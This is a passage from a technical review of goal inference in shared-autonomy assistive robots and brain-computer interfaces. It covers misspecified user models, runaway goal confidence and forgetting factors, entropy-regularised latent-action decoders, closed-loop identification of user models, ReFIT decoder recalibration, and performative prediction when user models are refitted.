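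*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related error, where a robot is wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who could not properly assess a cheaper package buys the one with flashy packaging, and the robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst possible one given what they really want, and updates strongly toward the opposite. Shared autonomy can produce a similar error. The fixed model treats releasing the joystick as choosing to stay put, but when the robot is already moving, releasing it means choosing to continue toward B. The model also treats a left push as moving toward A, when in practice it may mean arriving at B more slowly.

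The error in the example is systematic. For someone who wants B, the fixed model multiplies the odds of A by an average of 2.7 per command, where the correct factor averages 1. In log-odds, it adds an average of 0.39 per command in favour of A, when it should add 0.83 in favour of B. If the same person steered alone, each command would add an average of 1.17 in favour of B, so the assistance weakens the evidence even for a robot that interprets it correctly.

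### What the robot does next

At 7 to 1 for A, the robot stops moving toward B and turns left. The person sees it leaving the object they want and pushes right. The fixed model interprets this command correctly, because someone who wants B would push right whether or not the robot was helping. One push restores even odds, and a second makes them 7 to 1 for B. The robot speeds toward B again, the person relaxes or brakes, and the next left push erases B's lead.

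A longer calculation assumes that the robot moves fast toward whichever goal is more probable under the fixed model and stands still when the two are equally probable. It also assumes that people behave as the fixed model predicts while the robot stands still, as in the table while it moves toward B, and as the mirror image of the table while it moves toward A. For someone who wants B, the model's estimate in the long run favours B 76 per cent of the time, is level 22 per cent of the time and favours A 3 per cent of the time. About once every six or seven commands, B loses its lead and the robot stops. The estimated probability of B is 98 per cent or higher only a quarter of the time, no matter how long the person continues.

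In this example, the robot keeps losing confidence in the right goal, although it seldom settles on the wrong one. This happens because it interprets the person's response to good help as disagreement and their response to bad help as a clear instruction. Averaging over recent commands, as Chen and colleagues partly do, would make the robot's estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change of goal. It would not change how much a braking command counts, on average, as evidence about the goal.

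A robot could settle on the wrong goal if the person stopped correcting it. If they let go of the controls while the arm moved toward A, perhaps to see what it would do, the command score described above would count their lack of input near A as evidence for A. The robot would then become less and less likely to turn back.

There is some experimental evidence that people's reactions affect how stable the estimate is. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a joystick to control a robot arm as they put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling. The robot estimated the target from the joystick commands and a camera on its hand. In one condition, it did not reveal its estimate. In the other four, it showed or announced either its leading guess or its confidence in several candidates. The inference and the control rule were the same in all five conditions.

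When the robot showed or announced its estimate, the estimate matched the assigned target for more of the time, in both tasks and with every kind of display. The estimate also switched between targets less often (F(4,96) = 18.56 for shelving and 9.49 for sorting, both p < 0.001). The display did not change the robot's calculations, so the difference had to come through the person. Belsare and colleagues attribute it to how people adjusted their joystick input.

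The switches, labelled "corrective inputs" in the study, are changes in the robot's estimate, not corrections by the person. The result also does not show that the likelihood was wrong. People who can see the robot's guess may correct a bad one sooner or point more clearly at the object they want, which would help even a robot with a perfect likelihood. The study does show that the same inference code can produce a steady or an unsteady estimate depending on what the person knows about the robot. An evaluation on recorded commands from unassisted steering would miss this effect.

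### When the fixed model is good enough

The fixed model does not have to be accurate to find the right goal. Over many commands, it moves toward B for someone who wants B if

Σ_u p(u|h,B) · log[p(u|x,B)/p(u|x,A)] > 0

on average over the situations that arise. The weights are what people actually do, and the logarithm is how the fixed model scores it. In the example this reduces to a simple rule. Silence scores zero, and right and left pushes have equal and opposite scores, so the model works if people who want B push right more often than left. It fails in the table because they push right 10 per cent of the time and left 30 per cent of the time.

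People who merely rest are therefore much less of a problem than people who oppose the robot or brake. Suppose that while the robot helps, those who want B push right 30 per cent of the time, do nothing 65 per cent and push left 5 per cent. These rates are also far from the model's 70, 20 and 10 per cent, but each command still adds 0.49 to the log-odds of B on average. The robot's estimate therefore moves in the right direction, although the robot needs about 2.4 times as many commands as it would without assistance.

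Random pressing, like that in the bubble-popping game, can make the fixed model confident of a goal the person has given no sign of wanting. If people press right, left or nothing equally often, the average score is zero, but the scores still accumulate as a random walk. After 30 such commands, the model is at least 98 per cent certain of one of the two goals about three times out of four.

The more sharply the user model distinguishes between goals, the more a misread command distorts the robot's estimate. If the fixed model gave a left push a probability of 0.001 instead of the table's 0.1 for someone who wants B, a single braking command would multiply the odds in favor of A by 700. A lower β in the Boltzmann model limits the error from each misread command, but it also slows correct inference, and in the example it would not change the direction of the average error. Long episodes add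 to the risk. Aronson and Short identify runaway goal confidence as a problem in their control-theoretic analysis, and the more overconfident a robot becomes, the more commands it needs to correct its estimate.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) study how accurate a robot's model of human behaviour must be for the robot to infer what people want. They show that one can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preferences. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inference grows at most linearly with the error in the model. This linear bound is reassuring when assistance changes commands only a little. It is less reassuring when a robot with a large share of control makes people do nearly the opposite of what they would do alone, because the error in the model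 is then large.

A robot can also be useful when its estimate is poor. *Assisted Perception* (2020) describes an assistant that changes what users observe, and assumes that users do not adapt once it starts helping. It defends this assumption on practical grounds, arguing that if users do adapt, their performance tends to improve. But good results then depend on the user compensating, which takes effort and may be difficult for someone with limited control over their movements.

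The fixed model is safest where the robot has a small share of control, or moves slowly enough that people don't need to brake. It also does little harm where the possible goals require the same movement, as two neighbouring cups do until the hand is close. For other cases, a designer can record assisted trials with people who were told which object to pick up, then add up the fixed model's scores for each object across their commands. If the total is regularly higher for another object while the robot is moving toward the right one, the likelihood has to include the robot's behaviour.

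## How users steer the robot's estimate of their goal

To build a correct likelihood, a designer has to know how people react to assistance, but reactions vary from person to person and change with practice. In their control-theoretic analysis, Aronson and Short avoid this problem by asking what a person can make the assistance do. They treat the assistance as a machine that the person operates, which takes commands as input, produces motion as output, and has the goal belief as its internal state. The assistance still contains a fixed user model, but they do not assume that anyone behaves as that model predicts.

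### The estimate is a running total

Let ℓ_t(g) be the logarithm of the probability of goal g after t commands, and let v_t(g) be log p(u_t|x_t,g), the score that the latest command gives that goal. Bayes' rule then becomes

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + v_t.

Both ℓ and v are lists with one number per goal, and only the differences between the numbers affect the belief.

Control engineers call such a system an integrator. Its state is the sum of all past inputs, and it stays constant when the input stops. A command from a minute ago counts as much as the latest one. This is appropriate if the goal never changes, because every command is then evidence about the same goal. But if the person changes their mind, the old commands remain in the sum until the person cancels them by giving opposite ones.

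Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and each command toward A adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A against B. Twenty such commands bring the log-odds to 10, or about 22,000 to 1. If the person then decides on B, they need twenty equally strong commands toward B to get back to even odds, and forty to make the estimate favour B as strongly as it favoured A. The robot's estimate already gave A a probability of 99.3 per cent after the first ten commands. The second ten hardly affected the robot's behaviour, but they doubled the number of commands needed to return to even odds. This is the runaway goal confidence that Aronson and Short identify.

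Smoothing the belief may not solve the problem. Genua and colleagues multiply the probability of each goal by 0.2 + 0.8L, where L is the likelihood of the latest directional input and gaze, so a single stray glance cannot cut a goal's score below a fifth of its previous value. But the factors still multiply from step to step, and old evidence keeps its full weight. The operator's input also loses weight as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. When the belief puts 95 per cent on one of six objects and 1 per cent on each of the others, the controller gives a weight of 0.16 to following the operator's commanded position and 0.84 to approaching the inferred goals. An operator who changes their mind at that point has little direct control of the arm and must outweigh all the earlier evidence. Looking at the new object may make this easier, since gaze can provide strong evidence quickly.

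Assistance can hinder a user who changes goal late. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, a monkey steered a simulated robot through a brain implant, and the target jumped to a new place when the robot had covered about half the distance. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time with assistance and 79.7 per cent without it. When an obstacle appeared on the way instead, assistance raised the same monkey's success rate from 57.1 to 79.4 per cent. In some of the failures after a change of target, the assistance already strongly favoured the old target and overrode the monkey's late turn. This system predicts motion with a learned model, so the result does not test the integrator itself, but it shows the danger of an estimate that is too certain to be revised.

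The same work tested a version of hindsight optimization with 26 people. When an unwanted object stood in front of the one they wanted, the assistance sometimes wrongly identified the nearer object as the goal and kept the robot from leaving it. This version inferred the goal partly from the robot's past positions, so the robot's motion may have contributed to the error.

### Letting old evidence fade

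Aronson and Short propose a forgetting factor k between 0 and 1:

ℓ_t = kℓ_{t−1} + v_t.

A command from n steps ago counts only kⁿ times as much as a new one. Before each update, the robot raises its previous probability for each goal to the power k, which brings the probabilities a little closer to equal.

With k = 0.9 and the same steps of 0.5, the log-odds of A reach 4.4 after twenty commands. They can never pass 5, because at 5 the robot forgets 0.5 per step, exactly as much as it gains. If the person then switches to B, the log-odds after n commands are

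−5 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is below zero from the seventh command onward. Someone who had pushed toward A for an hour would also need only seven. The number does not depend on the size of the steps, as long as the commands in both directions are equally strong. It depends only on k. With k = 0.99, a reversal takes 69 commands. For a robot that updates fifty times a second, seven commands last 0.14 seconds and 69 last 1.4 seconds.

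Forgetting also limits how much the robot can learn from weak evidence. Without forgetting, commands that each add 0.1 to the total would eventually identify the goal, but with k = 0.9 the total settles at 1, which is a probability of 73 per cent. Forgetting also prevents random errors from averaging out over a long episode. At k = 0.9, the estimate is never more reliable than one based on 19 equally weighted commands, however many the robot receives. Prior knowledge about what the person usually wants also fades, unless the designer adds it back at every step.

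The robot's confidence also falls when the person rests. If the log-odds start at 5, the probability of A drops below 80 per cent after thirteen steps without evidence, or about a quarter of a second at fifty updates a second. A person who lets go because the robot is doing the right thing may therefore lose its help, unless resting counts as evidence for the goal, as it can when the hand is near an object.

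However, forgetting limits the damage from meaningless commands. In the earlier example of random pressing, the chance that the robot was at least 98 per cent certain of one goal after thirty presses was about 75 per cent. Setting k = 0.9 would cut that chance to about 29 per cent.

Another way to let old evidence fade is to assume that the goal can change. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* models five possible instructions, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying in force at the next update and a 2.5 per cent chance of changing to each of the others. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, provides the evidence. Using this filter instead of the latest prediction alone cut the rate of wrong switches from 3.84 to 1.05 per cent, with almost the same accuracy. But it made the robot overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence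 and its accuracy rose from 7.6 to 17.3 percentage points. Relying more on old evidence makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond when the user really does change their mind, so a designer has to choose how much of that evidence to keep.

### Which movements a person can obtain

Suppose the robot has full control of the motion and the person's commands affect only its belief. As in hindsight optimization, the robot chooses the action that minimizes Σ_g b(g) J_g(x,a). Aronson and Short point out that this limits the person to Pareto-optimal actions, meaning those for which no other action is better for one goal without being worse for another. If another action were better for one goal and no worse for the rest, its weighted sum would be lower and the robot would choose it instead.

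A person who wants the robot to back away from the table, for example to let someone reach across it, may have no way of telling it to. Moving back is worse whichever object on the table is the goal, so no belief about those objects makes it the best action.

Users may be unable to get the robot to take even some Pareto-optimal actions. Suppose going left has a cost of 0 if the goal is A and 10 if it is B, going right has a cost of 10 if the goal is A and 0 if it is B, and going straight has a cost of 6 either way. Going straight is Pareto-optimal, but whatever probabilities the robot assigns to A and B, at least one of the other two actions has an expected cost of 5 or less. A robot that minimizes expected cost therefore never goes straight, even if the person wants to keep both options open.

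When the robot has only partial control, the person's command also moves the arm, so these limits apply only to the assistance. The same is true of hindsight optimization with its penalty for departing from the command.

In a simplified setting, the analysis also shows where the assistance takes the arm. Let the assistance toward each goal be g − x, the straight line from the arm to that goal. The weighted average over the goals is

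Σ_g b(g)(g − x) = ĝ − x, where ĝ = Σ_g b(g) g.

The assistance pulls the arm toward ĝ, the average position of the goals weighted by their probabilities. This point always lies in the convex hull of the goals, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. For two goals the hull is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. If the arm starts outside the hull, the assistance pulls it inside, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the goals. Once the arm is inside, where it settles depends on those probabilities, which the person can change.

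### An invisible set point

Inside the hull, ĝ acts as a set point, a target value that an automatic controller tries to maintain. Aronson and Short compare this to cruise control, where the driver changes the target speed and the car works the throttle. Similarly, the user moves ĝ, and the robot moves the arm to it. But a driver can usually read the target speed on the dashboard, whereas nothing shows the user where ĝ is.

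This explains the stable points that people found in the cup-grasping study, where the cups stood inside a triangle of false goals. Every point inside a triangle corresponds to exactly one set of weights on its corners. If the person's commands happen to produce the weights for a point above a cup, the assistance brings the arm there and returns it after small disturbances. An integrator keeps those weights after the person lets go, as long as the lack of a command doesn't favour any of the three goals. With a forgetting factor, the weights would drift back toward equal values and the arm would slide toward the middle of the triangle. The robot in the study averaged directions instead of distances, so its balance points were not exactly at ĝ, but they also had to lie inside the triangle.

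Runaway confidence also affects how the set point responds to the person. If A and B are 20 centimetres apart and the odds start even, ĝ starts halfway between them. The first command toward A moves ĝ by 2.4 centimetres. After ten commands it is 1.3 millimetres from A, and the next ten have no visible effect. If the person then changes their mind and pushes toward B, the first ten commands move ĝ back by only 1.3 millimetres, so the person could reasonably conclude that the robot is ignoring them. The next ten move it almost 10 centimetres. With k = 0.9, three commands toward B move ĝ about 1.7 centimetres.

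When the arm blends the person's command with the assistance, a push does two things. It moves the arm directly, which stops when the person lets go, and it shifts ĝ, which lasts. If the robot's share of control is α and the belief stays fixed, a steady push u holds the arm at

ĝ + [(1 − α)/α] u.

When the robot's share of control, α, is 0.5, the person can hold the arm a distance |u| from the set point. That distance falls to |u|/4 at α = 0.8 and rises to 9|u| at α = 0.1. How hard it is for someone to overcome the robot's wrong belief therefore depends on the robot's share of control as well as its confidence.

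### Commands chosen for their effect on the belief

The Boltzmann user model treats each command as an attempt to move the arm effectively toward a goal. But a user who has learned how the assistance responds may choose a command to influence the robot's belief about that goal.

Suppose a person wants a cup that stands directly behind a block. The shortest path leads past the block, where the robot may infer that the block is the goal and hold the arm there. A person who has seen this happen may first push sideways to make the block a less probable goal. This would be a poor move toward the cup without assistance, but it is useful if it keeps the robot from stopping at the block. A robot with a fixed user model interprets the push as a mistake or as evidence that the person wants something on that side.

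A person may also keep pushing toward B long after the arm would have reached it without assistance, because the robot is still assisting toward A. The model counts each of these extra commands as new evidence for B. If the person then wants to go back to A, they have to outweigh that evidence as well with new commands toward A.

In the cup study, the robot's belief no longer described what people wanted, but it was useful for controlling the robot. Someone hovering above a cup might have left the robot with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for three points, none of which they wanted to reach. People could find useful probabilities by trial and error without knowing that the robot had a belief.

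The probability of such a command depends on the robot's current estimate of the goal, which is part of the history h_t but not of the arm's state x_t. Formal models of users who reason about the robot therefore have to represent what the user expects the robot to do. The control-theoretic analysis does not provide such a model, because it shows which commands would work but not which ones people give or how often they reason about the robot.

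### Keeping every goal within reach

A user can change the robot's estimate of their goal only if they can still indicate the new goal with the joystick. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) studies a system in which this was sometimes impossible. A joystick with one or two axes controls an arm with seven joints, so a neural network called a decoder converts each joystick input z into an arm movement. The movement also depends on the arm's state s and the robot's belief b about the user's goal. While the robot is unsure of the goal, pushing the joystick moves the arm toward one plate of food or another. Once the robot is confident, the same push controls fine movements such as cutting or scooping.

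A person can get stuck if their inputs have made the robot confident in the wrong goal. The robot then interprets every joystick input as a fine movement at that goal, so no input moves the arm toward another. Jeon and colleagues show that the assistance keeps the arm within some distance of the most likely goal, and that this distance shrinks as the robot's confidence grows. When the robot is fully confident and shares control equally with the person, the distance is at most the largest movement the decoder can produce. The person can move the arm to another goal only if the decoder still offers large movements toward the other goals.

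To preserve such movements, they change how the decoder is trained. For each state and belief, they add up how well all the possible inputs convey each goal:

p(g) ∝ Σ_z η(g,s,b,z),

where η scores how well input z conveys the intention to reach g. If every input leads to A, then p(A) = 1. The training loss is

‖e_a‖² + λ Σ_g p(g) log p(g).

The first term measures how badly the decoder reproduces the movements in human demonstrations. The second is −λ times the entropy of p, which measures how evenly the inputs are spread over the goals. With two goals, the entropy is 0 if every input leads to A and 0.69 if the inputs are split equally between the two. The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a more even spread.

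Jeon and colleagues tested the entropy term with simulated users, who used one joystick axis to steer toward one of two coffee cups. The users moved toward the wrong cup for a set number of steps and then tried to reach the other. Once they had spent long enough on the wrong cup, they could reach the other only with the entropy term. The term also helped simulated users who began with random inputs and gradually improved. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), a longer account of the method, keeps the term and adds another that discourages irregular responses to the joystick.

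With the entropy term, the robot's belief is still a running total of the evidence, so the person still has to cancel the old evidence, but the joystick now lets them do it. Ten students also used the system for two eating tasks, without the entropy term. In one task they had to reach three plates in turn, and over both tasks they finished faster with the combination of decoder and assistance than with any alternative. Real users may therefore manage some changes of goal without the term, perhaps because the students' joystick had two axes instead of one.

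### Replacing the list of goals

The 2026 system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* changes the list of goals as the person works. It uses a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses, in this case goals such as "open the oven". As usual, the robot updates the weights with every command by comparing the person's input over the last second with the movement it would make for each goal. At longer intervals, a language model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and proposes a new list.

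The length of the list depends on how varied the proposals are. The system asks the language model for many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. It goes through them until 1 − f/n reaches 0.95, where n is the number of proposals so far and f is the number that have come up only once. With 40 proposals, for example, at most two can be unique. The system then drops the unique ones and gives each remaining goal an initial weight in proportion to how often the model proposed it. Evidence about the old list therefore carries over mainly through the history the model sees.

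Three further rules make it hard for the robot to trap the person:

- No goal can have a weight above 0.95. With two goals and steps of 0.5, six opposite commands are always enough to reverse the estimate.
- If the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's movement for every goal on the list, the robot stops helping.
- The robot helps only when one goal has a weight above 0.8, and even then its share of control is just 0.1.

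Twelve people used a joystick to do household tasks in three scenes, and a trial counted as a success if they finished within 90 seconds. They compared the particle filter with direct control and two other assistance methods. One blended their commands with a pretrained robot policy and let them say their goal aloud. The other predicted the goal and then did the task by itself. In the two scenes for which the robot already had suitable skills, people succeeded more often and finished faster with the particle filter than with either of the other assistance methods. In the third scene, the robot started with no skills and learned from the person's corrections. By the third attempt everyone succeeded with the particle filter, compared with about 67 per cent with the pretrained policy. Success rates and times were similar to those with direct control, but people spent less time operating the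 joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred the particle filter.

The study compared complete systems, so it can't show how much the changing list contributed. No condition used the same assistance with a fixed list or without the cap on the weights, and the tasks did not require anyone to abandon a goal halfway. The robot's share of control was only 0.1, so people could override almost any mistake, which may explain much of why they did not feel trapped. Someone who cannot steer precisely may need the robot to do much more than a tenth of the work, and would then depend more on how quickly it revises its estimate of their goal.

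## Fitting a user model to data recorded while the robot was helping

The user model that the robot uses to guess a goal is usually built by fitting it to recordings of people. Recordings made while the robot is helping show the behaviour it will have to predict, but part of every command in them is a response to the robot. If the analyst doesn't separate that part out, the fitted model can be wrong about what people want.

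### A person who seems to care less

Suppose a person is trying to keep a robot hand over a mark on the table. Let x be the hand's distance from the mark, positive on one side and negative on the other. The command and the assistance are both velocities, so

dx/dt = u + a.

The robot pushes the hand back in proportion to the error, a = −lx, where l is the robot's gain. The person knows this, and minimises the total over time of

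qx² + u².

The number q says how much the person minds error compared with effort. This is a standard problem in control theory, and its solution is a command proportional to the error, u = −px. The remaining cost from position x is then px², and for the best command the running cost must exactly balance the rate at which the remaining cost falls:

q − p² − 2lp = 0, so p = −l + √(l² + q).

With q = 3, the person's gain p is 1.73 without help and 1 when l = 1. With help, the two gains add up to 2, so the hand returns to the mark faster, but the person contributes less of the correction.

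An analyst who ignores the robot sets l = 0 and uses q = p². For the assisted recordings this gives q = 1, so the analyst concludes that the person cares a third as much about accuracy as before. The correct formula, q = p² + 2lp, gives q = 3, the same as without help. An analyst who has only the hand's motion and attributes all of it to the person measures a gain of 2 and overestimates q as 4.

The correction works only if the person takes the robot into account. Someone with q = 3 who ignored the robot would keep a gain of 1.73, and the corrected formula would then give q = 6.46. A gain of 1 at l = 1 is therefore ambiguous, because it fits both a person with q = 3 who relies on the robot and a person with q = 1 who ignores it. Switching off the help would distinguish them, because the first person's gain would rise to 1.73 and the second's would stay at 1.

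*Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, by Inga, Eitel and colleagues, reports a comparison of this kind with 42 people. Each person used a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving line, for four minutes alone and four minutes with a motor gently turning the wheel the right way. The researchers fitted a cost function like the one above to about 15 seconds of each run. The weight on error, relative to effort, differed between the two conditions at the 0.1 per cent significance level, and the test statistic implies that at most two of the 42 people changed in the opposite direction to the rest. For the one participant whose recordings the paper plots, the cost function fitted without assistance predicted the wheel's angle under assistance fairly well, but not the torque the person applied.

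Inga and colleagues conclude that people's cost functions change when they share control. The scalar example suggests that part of the difference they found may come from how their model treats the motor's torque. The model takes the torque as a recorded outside signal that would have been the same whatever the person did, but the real motor recalculated it every 0.02 seconds from the wheel's current state. Treating the robot's push as a fixed signal in the scalar example gives q = p² + lp = 2, halfway between the naive answer and the right one. The fitted weight would fall from 3 to 2 even though the person cared as much as before. In either case, their practical advice to fit models for shared control to data recorded in shared control still holds. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) goes further in simulation, fitting the person's costs during the task with a game in which each side takes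 the other into account.

### What control engineers learned about feedback

Engineers often have to work out how a machine responds while its controller is running, because stopping the controller would be costly or make the machine unstable. They call this closed-loop identification. In shared autonomy, the unknown system is the person, whose input is what the hand and the robot are doing and whose output is the command. The arm and the assistance close the loop.

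Feedback causes two difficulties, which Enqvist explains for engineering students in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*. One is bias. Suppose the person's command u is −px plus a slow drift w, perhaps because their hand is tired. A drift to the right also moves the robot hand to the right, so x and w tend to have the same sign. A simple regression of u on x then attributes some of the drift to the person's response to the error.

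The bias can be extreme. If the drift is the only thing that disturbs the hand, the hand stays within some range of the mark, so x · dx/dt averages zero over a long recording. Since dx/dt = u − lx, the best-fitting line is u = +lx. The analyst would conclude that the person pushes away from the mark with strength equal to the robot's gain. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes the general form of this error, in which a method that ignores the direction of cause and effect estimates the inverse of the feedback instead of the process.

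Disturbances from elsewhere reduce the bias. If a fraction f of the variance of x comes from the person's own drift and the rest from independent causes, such as bumps to the arm, the regression estimates the person's gain as

p − f(p + l).

With p = l = 1, the estimate is −1 when f = 1, 0 when f = 0.5, and the correct value of 1 only when f = 0. A stronger robot increases the bias for the same f.

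The analyst can also remove the bias by modelling the drift. A model that predicts each command from the earlier ones can capture the slow change in w, rather than treating it as a response to x. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between the input and the noise in the output, and show how to build the noise model to avoid it. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), a comparison by the same researchers, found that most methods of this family differ mainly in how they describe the process and the noise. Enqvist explains that the direct version needs no knowledge of the controller. It does need a noise model flexible enough to describe the real noise, and recordings with enough variation.

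That last condition is also a difficulty, because a feedback loop may not produce enough variation to identify the model. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example with two unknown numbers and a controller whose output is always the same multiple (the gain) of what it measures. Infinitely many pairs of numbers then fit the data equally well, even if the gain is known. Switching the controller between two gains resolves the ambiguity.

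The same thing happens if a person responds to both the error and the assistance, for example with u = −kx + ca. When a is always −lx, the recordings determine only the sum k + cl. At l = 1, a total gain of 1 could mean k = 1 and c = 0, a person who ignores the assistance, or k = 1.73 and c = −0.73, a person who eases off in proportion to it. A robot can log its own assistance exactly, but the log is of little use here unless a sometimes differs from −lx.

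The robot can vary its assistance by adding small random pushes or by using a different l for a whole block of trials, and these methods measure different things. The person in the scalar example has learned that l = 1 and has already lowered their gain to 1. If a random push moves the hand, they correct the new error with the same gain. Analyzing the pushes would give c = 0, which would suggest that this person ignores the robot, although their gain without it would be 1.73. Only a change in l that lasts long enough for them to notice would reveal the adaptation.

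### Relabelling what the user intended

The same problem is more severe in brain–computer interfaces, where a decoder converts the activity of brain cells into cursor movement. Researchers often fit the decoder first to recordings of ordinary arm movements, but people and animals do not control a cursor with their brains exactly as they control an arm. They correct the cursor when they see it go wrong, so their brain activity depends partly on the decoder's errors.

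Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, therefore trained their decoder twice. Two monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex first controlled a cursor by moving an arm, and the researchers fitted an initial decoder. The monkeys then used that decoder to reach targets. For the second fit, the researchers kept the brain activity from this session but changed the recorded cursor velocities. They rotated each velocity to point straight at the target, and set it to zero whenever the cursor was on the target, where the monkey had to hold it still for half a second. They called the result ReFIT, for recalibrated feedback intention-trained.

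The monkeys reached targets at least twice as fast with the new decoder as with a standard one, and at 75 to 85 per cent of the speed of their own arms. Most of the gain came from stopping on the target. With the standard decoder, the cursor took only a little longer to reach a target for the first time, but it often overshot and needed several passes to settle. In a harder task, where targets could appear anywhere and the monkey had two seconds for each, one monkey worked for more than 90 minutes and succeeded over 98 per cent of the time. With the standard decoder, success fell below 40 per cent and the monkeys gave up within half an hour. The comparison does not show how much the relabelling helped, because the new decoder also corrected for the effect of the cursor's position on brain activity. Separate tests showed that assuming zero velocity on the target improved control by itself.

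Relabelling assumes that the monkey always wants to go straight to the target. This was a reasonable assumption because the researchers had chosen the target and rewarded the monkey with juice for reaching it. The decoder had no information about the targets during use. Gilja and colleagues discuss an earlier adaptive decoder that was updated without the targets and instead estimated the intended movements by smoothing its own output. It slowed the loss of performance over 29 days but never did better than at the start. They suggest that it kept the errors of its first fit because it lacked the targets.

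Other laboratories had mixed the correct movement into the cursor's motion during training and gradually phased it out, so they were in effect fitting a user model under assistance. Gilja and colleagues changed only the labels, not the task. They also assumed that the monkey knew the cursor's true position, an assumption that some later work on brain–computer interfaces does not make.

Later studies continued to use the method. In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*, Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues (2015) tested the system in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, and measured more than twice the performance of earlier trial participants. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* applied it to finger movements, where it reduced the tendency to circle a target without stopping.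 *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* combined ReFIT with a neural network. The combination reached 2.41 bits per second, compared with 2.12 for a carefully tuned version of the older filter. *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control* also kept the training in several steps, with a monkey making at least 375 movements by hand before the first decoder took over.

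Researchers could apply the idea to a robot arm by recording assisted trials in which people reach for assigned objects. The labels would be less reliable, since a person may be steering around an obstacle or braking instead of moving toward the object. The fit would also have to include the robot's movement, since that affects how a push should be interpreted.

### Refitting after every change

After a designer refits the user model and installs it, the robot helps differently, and people respond differently. The new recordings no longer match the model, so the designer fits it again. Repeated refitting may converge, but not necessarily to a correct model of the user.

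In the scalar example, suppose the robot ignores its own help and estimates q as p², then sets its gain to l = √q, the gain it would use to do the task alone. The person's true q is always 3, and they adapt fully to each new robot gain. If the robot starts without helping, its successive estimates are 3, 0.51, 1.34, 0.86 and 1.08, converging to 1. At that point the robot's gain is 1, and the model correctly predicts that the person's gain will also be 1. New recordings under the same assistance would keep matching the model's predictions, even though its estimate of q is a third of the true value.

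Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank predicts that a borrower may default, charges high interest, and so makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Repeated refitting chooses each new model to minimise the average loss on the data produced by the last one:

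θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The data change by at most ε times the change in the parameters. They measure the change in the data by earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
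- The loss curves upward everywhere with a strength of at least γ, so that it has one clear minimum (strong convexity).
- The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most s as the parameters or the data change (joint smoothness).

Convergence then requires ε < γ/s. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εs/γ, so people's reactions have to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. If any condition fails, in some cases refitting never converges. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the result in this form.

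One of their counterexamples translates easily to a robot arm. Let θ be the predicted probability that the person will correct the arm's approach to a cup. If θ is at least one half, the robot makes the correction itself and the person has nothing to do. Otherwise, it leaves the approach alone and the person has to step in. Each refit therefore reverses the prediction, and θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the designer instead pools the data from all rounds, θ approaches one half, which is the best available value even though no stable model exists. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds gives convergence to a stable model for a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest data alone.

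Even when refitting converges, another model may have a lower average error once its effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the outcome that the situation favours has probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Refitting leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both equal to 0.2, the stable model predicts 0.75 and is exactly right, while the model with the lowest error predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. The second model's overconfidence lowers its error by making the outcome more predictable. The distance between the two kinds of model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so it is small when people hardly react to the model.

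An accurate user model does not necessarily help a robot assist people. Under guided autonomy in the bubble-popping game, a model that predicted random key presses would have been accurate for many players, but using it would have given them no reason to start aiming again. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is doubtful because people may react differently to a robot they used last month.

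### Fitting each user's rationality

A simpler way to adapt a user model is to keep its form and fit only β, the number in the Boltzmann model that sets how reliably a person gives good commands. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, did this for 24 people without motor impairments and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half used a three-axis joystick, and the others used a sip-and-puff interface, operated by breathing into a tube.

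In this work by Jain and Brenna Argall, each person first steered the arm through a training task without assistance. The robot then set β to the value that minimised the log-loss of its goal predictions, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Predictions were significantly better with a person's own β than with values fitted to other people (p < 0.001). Joystick users had higher β values than sip-and-puff users, so β depends on the interface as well as the person.

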